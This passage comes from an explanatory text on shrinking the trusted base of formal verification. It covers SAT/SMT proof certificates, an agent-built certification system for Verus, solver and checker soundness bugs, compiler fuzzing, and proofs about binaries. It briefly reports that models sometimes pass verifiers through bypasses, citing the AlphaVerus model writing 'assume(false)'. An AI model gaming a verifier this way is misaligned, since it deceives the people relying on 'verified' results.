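At the core of most SMT solvers is a SAT solver, which decides formulas built from true-or-false variables. These formulas consist of clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Tobias Philipp, who also ran the SPARK project, gives this example in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*:

1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
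3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

Each of the four ways to choose *x* and *y* violates one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Trying every combination is hopeless for a formula with 300 variables. A certificate instead adds new clauses that follow from the old ones, until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Here two steps are enough:

| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
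|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *x* | 1, 2 | Supposes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which violates clause 2. |
| 6 | empty | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces *x* to be true and clause 3 forces *y* to be true, which violates clause 4. |

The hint names the earlier clauses to use, in order. For each step, the checker follows a short procedure:

```
suppose that every literal of the new clause is false
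for each clause in the hint, in order:
    cross out the literals already known to be false
    if none is left:   accept the step
    if one is left:    record that literal as true
    otherwise:         reject the certificate
if the hint runs out:  reject the certificate
```

The hints in an LRAT certificate identify which clause the checker should use next. The checker reads each clause in a hint once, so its running time depends on the length of the certificate and not on how hard the formula was to solve. The certificate can omit the solver's dead ends, even if there were millions. DRAT, an older format, has no hints, so its checkers have to search for the right clauses.

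The checker always rejects a bad certificate. If someone shortened the example to a single step that adds the empty clause with the hint "1", the checker would find two open literals in clause 1 and reject the certificate.

Verification queries also involve numbers, functions and statements about all values, which need other kinds of steps. Philipp's system uses a modified z3 that writes them. In the loop example, one step names the value to put in place of *j* in the second line, which is *k*. For the case *k* < *i*, the solver then has three inequalities that cannot all hold:

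*v*[*k*] ≤ *m*,  *m* ≤ *m′*,  *m′* < *v*[*k*]

The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, here 1, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies, adds up both sides and gets 0 < 0. Finding the value *k* and the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. If z3 cannot justify a step, it writes an explicit hole. The hole always fails the check, but the certificate can still pass if the final empty clause does not depend on it.

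### A system built by agents

Philipp's system aims to remove the solvers and the AI agents from the trusted base. Agents, almost all running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs, including the changes to z3. A human reviews only the specifications. Once a specification passes review, software blocks the agents implementing it from editing it.

Most certificate formats have two checkers, one generated from Isabelle and a faster one written in Rust and verified with Verus. Each checker has a proof that if it accepts a certificate, the formula is unsatisfiable. A Verus query counts as certified only if both checkers accept its certificate.

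Only one checker handles queries about bit-vectors, which are fixed-width numbers that the solver treats as rows of bits. A verified translation turns such a query into clauses, the SAT solver CaDiCaL produces an LRAT certificate for them, and a verified checker confirms the certificate.

Verus verified the fast checkers and relies on z3, so using those checkers alone to check z3's answers would be circular. To remove that dependence, Philipp had the system certify all the answers that z3 gave while Verus was verifying the checkers. Checking these certificates with the fast checker would add little assurance, for the same reason that rechecking con-leche's proof with con-leche adds little. But the checker generated from Isabelle, which doesn't depend on Verus or z3, accepted them too, and this removes the circularity.

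Certificates alone would miss a lost "+ 1", since the faulty query really is unsatisfiable. The system therefore also uses translation validation, which means checking the output of each run of a translator instead of proving the translator correct once. A validator reads Verus's log of the AIR code, recomputes the verification condition, and compares it with the query that Verus sent to z3. An Isabelle theorem shows that if the verification condition is valid, no execution of the AIR code reaches a failing assertion. The validator then writes out the exact text it has compared, and the certificate has to refute that text. Validation would expose a "+ 1" lost between AIR and SMT-LIB, but not one already missing from the AIR code.

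The validator relies on a specification of AIR. Agents that had not written the specification reviewed it six times, and it failed four of those reviews, even though the validator had reported complete success on the project's own code in every round. One reviewer built a query with an unusual symbol name that the validator and the certificate checker split into different tokens. Each program was correct about the query as it had read it, but together they approved a false result. The agents made both programs use the same token rules and compared them on two million random or altered inputs without finding another disagreement.

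The final system certified and validated every query from 20 crates, as Rust calls its packages:

| Code | Queries | Accepted by both checkers | Accepted by the bit-vector chain | Verus's own time | Certification and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker for answer-set programs | 1,944 | 1,940 | 4 | 75 s | 545 s |
| Checker for SMT certificates | 1,394 | 1,387 | 7 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| Checker for LRAT certificates | 195 | 193 | 2 | 18 s | 32 s |
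| 17 example crates | 193 | 190 | 3 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 3,710 | 16 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

(Answer-set programs describe search problems as sets of logical rules. The system also certifies answers from a solver for them.)

The total times are close only because Verus took so long on one crate, the checker for SMT certificates. Excluding that crate, Verus took 114 seconds and certification took 602, more than five times as long. Even that is fast enough for a check that a team runs before a release. All the times come from one laptop that was also running other tasks.

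The perfect coverage shows that the format handles the code the agents built it for, but it is weak evidence that the format would handle other people's code. About 95% of the queries come from the three checkers. Of the example crates, nine come from Philipp's Verus tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to survey Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Verus's standard library is a somewhat better test, since its developers wrote it for other purposes. In a separate run, the system certified 95.9% of the library's proof obligations. Most of the rest involve nonlinear arithmetic or structures based on real numbers. The system also can't certify queries that use strings or the solver's built-in theory of arrays.

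All the agents used models from one family, which is another limit. The reviewers worked without seeing the authors' private output, but a blind spot in the model could affect both. This matters less for the proofs, because Isabelle's kernel checks those for one checker and Verus checks those for the other. Nothing similar protects the specifications, the parsers that read input files, or the reviews. Copies of one model have even more in common than the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair.

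### Wrong answers and wrong proofs

While testing these checkers against other tools, the agents found soundness bugs in five solvers and three proof checkers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* includes a small example of each, among them:

| Tool | Input | Error |
|---|---|---|
| z3 | a set *B* ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3} with 0 ∈ *B* and *B* ∪ *B* of size 4 | "unsat", although *B* = {0, 1, 2, 3} works |
| z3 with a non-default option | −4 ≤ *x* ≤ 4 and (*x* div 5) div 2 ≠ 0 | "unsat", although *x* = −1 works |
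| Boolector, and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 in some cases | "let *a* = 5 and *b* = *a*", where *b* should get the old value of *a* | *b* gets the value 5 |
| clasp, a solver for answer-set programs | a rule whose condition mentions one of its own results | "unsatisfiable", although two solutions exist |
| lrat-check, a proof checker | an empty clause with no hint | accepts it for a satisfiable formula |
| lrat-trim, a proof checker | *x* ∨ ¬*x* as a hint | treats it as if it forced *x* to be true |
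| drat-trim, a proof checker | the variable number 010 | reads it as an octal number, 8 |

(SMT-LIB requires division to leave a non-negative remainder, so −1 div 5 is −1, and −1 div 2 is also −1.)

The solver bugs show that z3 still has soundness errors, even after earlier researchers found dozens with random tests. The bugs do not show that Verus has accepted a faulty program, since Verus does not generate queries about z3's finite sets or use the options that cause the other z3 errors. The system would not have certified any of z3's wrong answers, because either its parser rejects the input or the certificate fails.

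The bugs in the proof checkers are more worrying for anyone who relies on certificates. lrat-check can accept a one-line proof that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, so it offers no protection against a solver or a model that outputs such a line. Someone had already reported this bug and proposed a fix before the agents found it. Bugs like these are a good reason to prove even a small checker correct.

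Philipp reported most of the bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both bugs in clasp, and z3's developers had closed all three z3 reports, two of them with a fix.

Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built, failed in a different way. It is meant to be easier to trust than Z3. It has 13,612 lines of Rust besides the SAT solver it uses, and it writes a proof for every "unsat" answer. The agents gave it an input that amounts to this:

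```
declare an integer x
push
    assert x = 1
pop
assert x = 2
check
```

The command `pop` discards everything asserted since `push`, so only *x* = 2 remains, which is satisfiable. Sundance ignored both commands, combined *x* = 1 with *x* = 2, and returned "unsat" with a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, which is a valid refutation of *x* = 1 ∧ *x* = 2 but not of the input.

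Shah and colleagues had checked the proof of every "unsat" answer in their own evaluation, and all passed except one that timed out. Tests like this confirm that a proof's steps are valid. To confirm that the proof is about the right problem, the checker must read the original input itself and match every assumption in the proof to an assertion that is still in force. Philipp's SMT checkers do this, which is why their parsers remain in the trusted base. Sundance's developers plan to fix the fault.

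### Mistakes made before the query exists

The stages from Rust through VIR to AIR have no comparable check. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in these stages in the version of Verus that the project used. Any of them allows an ordinary crate to "prove" a false statement without `assume` or another verification bypass.

Two of the bugs concern recursive types. Verus, like Lean, has to reject contradictory types such as `Bad`. It failed to reject them when the recursion passed through an associated type, a Rust feature that lets each implementation of an interface choose its own type. The third bug is in a tactic that proves facts by computing. The tactic treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal.

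Certificates cannot catch these bugs because the query Verus writes already contains the mistake and really is unsatisfiable. z3 answers correctly, both checkers accept the certificate, and the validator confirms that the query matches the AIR code.

Philipp argues that the bugs do not affect the system's own guarantees. The checkers' code does not use the faulty features, and every certificate must also pass a checker built without Verus. This is convincing for the checkers, but it does not help someone who uses Verus to verify a web server, because no second verifier checks that program. If a model wrote the server and used one of these features, the user would get a false "verified" with a complete set of valid certificates.

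*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2024) lists the verifier itself as trusted, and the developers of Verus do not currently intend to verify it. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) proves in Rocq that a large part of Verus's type system is sound, including its special types for reasoning about shared memory. The proof is about an idealised version of Rust and Verus, and verifying the actual implementation was explicitly not a goal. It could rule out a mistake in the rules it covers, but not a mistake in how Verus applies them, as happened when Verus missed the forbidden types.

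Users can also add unproved facts with an `assume` statement or an `external_body` attribute. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* describes a less obvious risk in the `external` attribute, which makes Verus ignore a piece of code. The attribute is usually harmless, because verified code cannot call ignored code. It is riskier on the implementation of a trait, Rust's term for an interface. Verus leaves some trait checks to the Rust compiler, so ignored code can still change which programs Verus accepts. For example, a programmer can declare without proof that a type is safe to pass between threads.

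Models sometimes use such bypasses to pass the verifier. Philipp cites the AlphaVerus project, in which a language model learned to satisfy Verus by writing `assume(false)`, from which any claim follows.

### Other ways to shrink the base

A proof assistant can use a solver without trusting it by replaying the solver's proof. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a tactic that sends a Lean goal to cvc5, translates cvc5's proof into Lean step by step, and gives the whole proof to Lean's kernel. The tactic supports about 200 of cvc5's proof rules, or roughly 30%, and the user has to prove any step it can't translate. *crush* (2026) describes a similar tool whose users can add translations for new kinds of steps. This tool also has gaps, partly because cvc5 can't write proofs in the required format for every theory it can solve. A gap in either tool means more work for the user but does not weaken the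 guarantee.

Replay works especially well here because the goal is already a statement in Lean's logic. If the tactic translated it wrongly for cvc5, the resulting proof would not prove the goal, and the kernel would reject it. A program verifier has no such statement to check the proof against, because the formula it sends to the solver is itself a translation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs, warns that even with a certificate that a kernel can check, users may still be trusting this translation.

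*Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) addresses the encoding for Boogie, on which Dafny depends. Boogie has over 30,000 lines of C#, and its developers change it often, so a proof about the code itself would be very hard to write and maintain. The researchers instead added a module that produces an Isabelle proof for each successful run. The proof shows that if the final formula is valid, the Boogie program is correct. It covers the stages that cut loops open at their invariants, remove assignments, and generate the formula.

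Removing assignments shows what can go wrong. Boogie gives a variable a new name each time its value changes:

```
j := j + 1     becomes     assume j1 = j0 + 1
```

If Boogie failed to use a new name, it would produce `assume j0 = j0 + 1`, which is never true. A verifier considers only executions that satisfy every assumption. No execution could satisfy this one, so every later assertion would pass, whatever the program did.

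The module produced proofs for 96 of 100 programs from Boogie's test suite. The researchers chose programs that used only supported features or were easy to rewrite, so the rate for typical Dafny programs could be much lower. The module did not support Boogie's maps and bit-vectors. For ten short algorithms, the proofs were 41 to 89 times as long as the programs, and Isabelle took 19 to 53 seconds to check each program. Parthasarathy and colleagues consider this acceptable because a team needs such a proof only when it releases a version. They also describe earlier work on Why3, which SPARK uses. That work validates how Why3 rewrites its formulas but does not connect the formulas to the program.

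*Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) describes the same approach for Viper, a verification language one step closer to the source code. Tools for Rust and other languages build on Viper, which translates its programs into Boogie. Isabelle accepted the generated proof of this translation for all 72 test files.

These methods check different parts of the path from a program to a solver's answer:

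| | Translation into an intermediate language | Translation into a formula | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus on its own | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* | trusted | checked | checked |
| Parthasarathy and colleagues | trusted | checked, except for early stages | trusted |
| *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* | checked from Viper to Boogie | trusted | trusted |
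| *Lean-SMT* and *crush* | none; the goal is already in Lean | checked | checked |

In principle, a verifier based on Viper could combine several of these checks, leaving only the translation from the source language into Viper unchecked. Checking that translation requires a formal definition of the source language, which for Rust is a large project in itself.

The remaining option is to avoid solvers. In *ARMOR*, Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues verified software that checks X.509 certificates, the files that prove a website's identity to a browser. They chose the proof assistant Agda partly because it has a smaller trusted base than languages that rely on SMT solvers. The proofs took 12 person-months, and the verified program is much slower than ordinary libraries.

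ARMOR's trusted base is still considerable. It contains 5,655 lines of specification, 4,077 lines of unverified code that converts names to a standard form, and 435 lines that connect Agda to Haskell. It also includes Agda, a Haskell compiler and about 23,000 lines of Haskell libraries. Two of Agda's optional features can together produce a contradiction in its logic. ARMOR's main file turns on both, but Debnath and colleagues point out that the file does not define the kind of type that causes the problem.

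Language models weaken the main argument for solvers, which is that solvers save people from writing proofs by hand. Philipp describes a recent project by Ho and colleagues that verified Rust code from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Aeneas translated the code into Lean, agents wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them. The agents did the kind of work that took ARMOR's developers a year. Users must still trust Aeneas, and also Lean's compiler because some of the proofs use native evaluation, but they do not have to trust an SMT solver.

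## Tests of compiled programs: compilers, runtimes and unproved code

The theorem about `isort` concerns a definition in Lean's logic, but a processor runs machine code that other programs produced from that definition. A second kernel or a certificate can strengthen the case for the theorem, but neither would expose a compiler that mistranslated the sort. To find such faults, people have to test the compiled program or prove something about the machine code.

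### From the proved definition to the binary

Besides the code generator, the compiler and the runtime, a verified program often relies on two kinds of code that its proof does not cover. The first is foreign functions, which are routines in another language, usually C, that the verified code calls. The proof assumes that they behave as described. The second is unproved modules, which are parts of the program itself that nobody has proved anything about.

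A project that verifies existing code uses a tool to translate the program into logic, so it needs no code generator. Aeneas did this for the SymCrypt library. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,680 lines of Rust written for SymCrypt. Some of this code, including ML-KEM, is already in the library, and the rest is experimental. Aeneas works from the Rust compiler's intermediate code, which another tool, Charon, extracts.

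SymCrypt's code is fast partly because it uses intrinsics, functions that each represent a single processor instruction, such as one that adds four pairs of numbers at once. Aeneas cannot analyze the inside of these functions, so the researchers replaced them with stand-ins during verification. They wrote 122 of the stand-ins in Rust, mostly by copying the processor vendor's pseudocode line by line, and described the other 11 with axioms. The production build does not contain the stand-ins, so the proof applies to the production code only if the stand-ins match the real instructions. The researchers reviewed each stand-in against the vendor's manual and ran the Rust ones alongside the real instructions on the same inputs.

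Their trust list also includes the Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas, Lean's kernel and the code that calls SymCrypt. It excludes leaks of secrets through timing. SymCrypt's developers check the compiled binaries for these leaks, which is the right place to look because a compiler can turn source code without secret-dependent branches into machine code that has them.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a similar pipeline and draws its trust boundary at Lean's kernel. This is fair for the AI provers, whose output the kernel checks, but the kernel cannot check whether the Lean definitions match the Rust code. Hax, one of the pipeline's two translators, is known to change the meaning of some Rust patterns. The team avoided the problem by using Hax only on simple functions with bounded loops.

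### Random tests of compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of wrong code produced by the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu 8.04.1. A short function sets one variable to 1 and another to 255, and returns whether the first is greater. It should return 0, but the compiled function returned 1 at every optimisation level. Standard GCC did not have this bug, so an audit has to identify the exact compiler build as well as the compiler's name.

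The testing tool Csmith writes random C programs that each print a checksum of their variables. A script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority's, that compiler is probably at fault. The comparison works only if the program has a single correct result, which is hard to arrange in C. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where it may choose between several results. Csmith analyses each program while generating it, so that no test depends on undefined or unspecified behaviour.

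In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. GCC's developers gave 25 of them the highest priority, the level that blocks a release. Every compiler the group tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved in Rocq that most of its passes preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, but only in the unproved parts. About six CPU-years of testing found none in the proved passes. This result is unusually informative because Csmith had found bugs in the corresponding parts of every other compiler it tested.

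Csmith tests only part of C, because its programs contain no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory. Comparing compilers also fails to reveal a mistake that most of them share. And a tool like this finds fewer bugs over time as developers fix the ones it reveals. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight without finding a fault. LLVM's developers had by then been fixing the bugs Csmith found for years, so those that remained were mostly ones its programs could not trigger.

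The same pattern appeared in larger verified systems. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. These systems spread data or work across several computers, and their developers had proved the correctness of the code that keeps the computers in agreement. Fonseca's group found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Most were at the interfaces between verified and unverified code, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. The group then built a toolkit to test these places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

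The two studies are evidence about where to look for bugs, but they don't measure how often verified software fails in use, because both teams looked for bugs on purpose and neither counted how many users ran into them. A tester with limited time will probably find more bugs by sending malformed packets to the unproved network code than by testing the proved protocol again.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

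A test from April 2026 applied this to a library that language models had written and proved. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, an implementation in Lean of the zlib compression format. One of its main theorems states that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it returns the original data:

```
decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data
```

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a Claude agent attacked the library over a weekend. The researcher first removed all theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. They also removed an optional link to the ordinary C version of zlib, leaving only Lean code.

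The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which runs a program on many mutated inputs to find crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, totalling 105,823,818 executions. They tested six entry points to the library, including those for unpacking ZIP archives, decompressing gzip files and compressing data. The agent also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib, and built versions of the program that stop as soon as they misuse memory.

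The fuzzers found no memory fault in the Lean application code. In code that the proofs did not cover, they found a heap overflow in Lean's runtime and a denial-of-service bug in lean-zip's archive parser.

The heap overflow comes from an addition that wraps around. To store an array of bytes, the runtime reserves 24 bytes for its own records plus one byte for each element. A machine integer has a fixed number of digits, and a sum that is too large loses its leading digit. With two decimal digits, 24 + 99 gives 23 instead of 123. The sum for an extremely large array wrapped around in the same way, so the runtime reserved a very small block of memory. It then read data from the file into that block and past its end, overwriting whatever was stored after it.

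A proof about lean-zip could not have revealed this, because in Lean's logic an array can have any natural number as its length, and adding 24 to a natural number never makes it smaller. The wrap-around exists only in the C++ code that implements arrays. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that date, and therefore any Lean program that let an outsider choose how many bytes to read. A fix was pending when the article appeared. The counter overflow that Lean's developers fixed in August also came from a fixed-width number in the runtime, so this kind of arithmetic deserves particular attention in an audit.

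The archive parser had a simpler bug. A ZIP file records the size of each of its parts, and the parser requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A tiny file with a huge recorded size made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program makes this comparison and rejects such a file. lean-zip's developers had proved theorems about compression, decompression and checksums, but none about this module.

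The two bugs are connected because the oversized request that triggered the overflow reached the runtime through the archive parser. If the parser had checked the stated size, a ZIP file could not have triggered either bug, although other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault. Proving that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have required adding this check.

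The clean result for the Lean code also needs careful interpretation. The round-trip theorem applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send files that no ordinary compressor would produce. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the fuzzers' inputs. The absence of memory faults on those inputs is mainly evidence about the Lean language and its compiler, which together prevent a program from reading outside an array. Fuzzers that watch for crashes also ignore wrong output, so these tests would have passed even if the decompressor had returned the wrong bytes for some unusual but valid file.

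Even 105.8 million executions cover few of the possible inputs. There are about 4.3 billion different four-byte files, so the whole campaign could have tried at most 2.5% of them. Fuzzers can still find bugs because they mutate files that reach new parts of the code.

### Proofs that run compiled code

Compiler bugs can normally affect only the step from the definition to the running program. If a proof uses native evaluation, they can also cause a false theorem to be accepted.

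Suppose a user wants to prove that a certain large number is prime. The user writes a function `check` that tests the number, and proves once that if `check` returns true, the number is prime. It remains to show that `check` does return true. Lean's tactic `decide` leaves this to the kernel, which works through the function's definition as it did with `n + 1` and `succ n`. For a long calculation that can be hopelessly slow. The tactic `native_decide` takes a shortcut:

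1. Lean compiles `check` to machine code.
2. It runs the machine code.
3. If the result is "true", Lean adds the statement `check = true` as an axiom.
4. The kernel combines the axiom with the user's theorem and accepts that the number is prime.

The kernel never evaluates `check` in these steps. If the compiled code returns "true" where the definition returns "false", Lean adds a false axiom, from which any statement can be proved.

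In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a case in which compiled Lean code behaved differently from its definition in Lean's logic. The code was a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When the requested position is far beyond the end of the string, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the result was empty, while native evaluation could prove that the same result was non-empty. From this contradiction the company derived a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long.

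The company used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch while testing new code review instructions. The mismatch affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report, and one for the remaining mismatch five days later. A user who knew Lean's three standard axioms would have noticed the problem by running `#print axioms`, which listed an extra axiom that `native_decide` had created under the theorem's own name.

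This mismatch could also have affected verified programs whose proofs don't use native evaluation. For example, a parser might be proved to return an empty field whenever a position lies beyond the end of the input. The theorem would be valid and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the compiled parser could still return the whole input. Only an enormous position would trigger the fault, but an attacker who controls a number in a file can supply one, as lean-zip's archive parser shows.

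Ho and colleagues use native evaluation in the SymCrypt proofs, through `native_decide` and `bv_decide`. `bv_decide` proves facts about fixed-width numbers by translating them into clauses for a SAT solver and running a compiled checker on the solver's certificate. The checker is proved correct in Lean, so users do not have to trust the solver, but they do have to trust the compiler that produced the checker's machine code. The string bug has no obvious bearing on proofs about encryption, but it shows that a disagreement between Lean's logic and its compiled code can go unnoticed in a basic library function until someone looks for it.

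### Verified compilers

A verified compiler comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source code does. CompCert's theorem is roughly that, if compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the source program could do. A mistake in a proved pass would make this theorem false, so users don't have to trust those passes.

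CompCert's users still have to trust the formal definitions of its source and target languages. If the definition of C misdescribes how C rounds a division, the compiler can follow the definition and still produce programs that round incorrectly. Yang and colleagues warned in 2011 that such definitions are complex and easy to get wrong, and that parsers, libraries and file access usually remain outside the proof. CompCert also relies on an ordinary assembler and linker to produce the executable, and it runs as OCaml code that Rocq generated from the verified definitions.

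CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, closes more of these gaps. Its proof covers the machine code and the runtime's garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory. Its developers also used the compiler to compile itself inside the logic of a proof assistant, so the theorem applies to the compiler's own machine code. Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, uses CakeML for this reason. Users must still trust the model of the processor, the proof assistant that checked the proof, and a small amount of C code for input and output.

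CertiCoq, now called CertiRocq, compiles Rocq's own language to C or WebAssembly. It could replace the unverified code generator for programs proved in Rocq, though its C output still needs a C compiler. Its developers have verified a large part of it. One missing piece was a pass that gives every intermediate result a name:

```
f (g x)     becomes     let y = g x in f y
```

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved a compiler pass correct in about 96 hours. One of the compiler's developers had tried to do this by hand and given up. The model's template was an earlier proof of a similar pass, which had taken human experts several months. People guided the model but wrote no Rocq themselves. The new proof is about 7,800 lines long.

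The new theorem covers only source programs that terminate. If a source program runs forever, as a server should, the theorem does not rule out that the compiled version stops and returns an answer. The model found that the template's method for programs that run forever did not work for this pass, and proved a counterexample to show why. The theorem for whole programs is also weak when the result is a function, because it requires only that the compiled program also return some function. Neither limit would matter for a program that sorts a list and prints it.

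The experiment suggests that verifying compilers is quickly becoming less work, at least where a similar proof exists to copy from. As with con-leche, somebody still has to read the theorem, because the two limits above are easy to miss in a summary that calls the pass "verified".

Developers can also use an ordinary compiler without trusting it by applying translation validation to its output. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof about its C code, did this with GCC. Their tools convert the binary into logic and use SMT solvers to show that it does what the C code requires. A bug in GCC then matters only if the comparison misses it. The check has to run again for each new binary.

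### Proofs about machine code

The most direct approach is to prove the theorem about the binary rather than the source code. Anthropic and the company Theorem did this in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

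The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass a file's bytes to it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team proved a theorem about each of 239 such programs, stating that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. A fuzzer checks the same property one input at a time, so it can't practically cover every input as the proofs do.

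OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs, or some 600,000 lines for a binary with 18,000 instructions. The bugs that Claude found and fixed include a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. For libraries that needed such a fix, the theorem applies to the repaired version, so it gives no assurance to anyone who has not updated.

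The property is much weaker than correctness. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless the test program checked the result. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved a functional property, that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation follows the published standard for the format.

These proofs depend on a model of the machine rather than on the C compiler. The model describes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and Linux's responses to the program's requests. It covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their libraries in one file, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on Intel-compatible or ARM processors, with a different C library loaded at run time. A user with an ordinary laptop therefore runs a different binary from the one in the theorem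 and has to trust a compiler. The proofs are still good evidence about that user's copy, since most memory errors come from the source code that both binaries share, but this evidence is closer to a very thorough test than to a proof.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to close this gap for x86, the instruction set of most laptops and servers. The theorem covers one small program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including everything glibc, the usual C library on Linux, does in between. This takes far more work than the program's size suggests. Before a simple program's own code begins, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the smaller C library in Anthropic's project, does on RISC-V. One string-comparison routine has 316 instructions in glibc's optimised version and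 14 in musl's.

The theorem assumes the same processor model as the developers' test machine, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from other programs. It allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden first. Some of these assumptions would fail on an ordinary server, so the result is best seen as a demonstration that such proofs are possible on x86.

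In November Google DeepMind used the same approach to prove a stronger property. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved that the unmodified ARM machine code of Signal's messaging library keeps conversations secret and authenticates the participants, even after certain kinds of compromise. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor model. The trusted part is short enough for a person to read, though few would, and is many times smaller than a compiler.

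Leip argues that working on binaries reduces the trusted base, because one model of a processor serves programs from every compiler and language. This is convincing for a team that verifies many programs, since it writes and reviews the model once and each further program adds only its own specification. The advantage is less clear for a single program in a language that already has a verified compiler, since someone would have to write and review a processor model to avoid trusting compiler passes that already have a proof.

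A processor model can contain mistakes too. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, verified SP1, a virtual machine based on RISC-V, and lists the processor model among the parts it trusts. The model comes from a formal specification that the RISC-V community maintains and another tool translates into Lean, so both the specification and the translation have to be right. Many projects use the official specification, and their developers would notice errors. Teams can also test a model by running it and a real processor on the same random instructions, much as Ho and colleagues did with their intrinsics.

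A language model can write assembly directly, which leaves no source code to compile. In an experiment that zkSecurity describes, agents write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean. The idea goes back to a 2013 paper, but writing both the assembly and the proofs by hand was too laborious for most purposes. Reviewers have to rely on the specification, because hardly anyone can judge thousands of lines of assembly by reading them.

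| Approach | No longer trusted | Trusted instead |
|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | the proved compiler passes | formal definitions of the source and target languages |
| Translation validation of the binary | the compiler, for this binary | the comparison tool and its solvers; definition of the source language; processor model |
| Proof about the binary | code generator, compiler, linker, and libraries inside the binary | models of the processor and operating system |
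| Assembly with a proof | code generator and compiler | processor model; assembler, unless the proof covers the final bytes |

All four approaches leave the specification, the hardware and the proof checker in the trusted base. The checker is itself a compiled program, so it is subject to the regress that Thompson described. The approaches differ in how long their results last. A verified compiler's theorem applies to every program compiled with it, while a proof about a binary applies to one sequence of bytes. A security update or a new compiler version changes those bytes, and someone then has to repair the proof before it covers the program in use. Agents make that repair much less work than it was, but a team with an urgent fix may have to choose between waiting for the proof and releasing without it.

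## Specifications that were proved and still wrong

Even a proof about the exact bytes a processor runs covers only the properties in its specification. If the specification is wrong or omits something important, a faulty program can pass every check even though the checker, solver and compiler all work correctly. The SPARK project is a good example because Philipp recorded what the proofs established for each module and how each remaining defect was found.

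### What the SPARK proofs covered

AI agents wrote almost all of the project's 77.7 thousand lines, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 verification conditions. The strength of the result varies from module to module:

| Module | Thousand lines | Conditions | Proved to compute the right result | Proved only free of run-time errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33.1 | 34,820 | SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | Ed25519 and all schemes designed to resist quantum computers |
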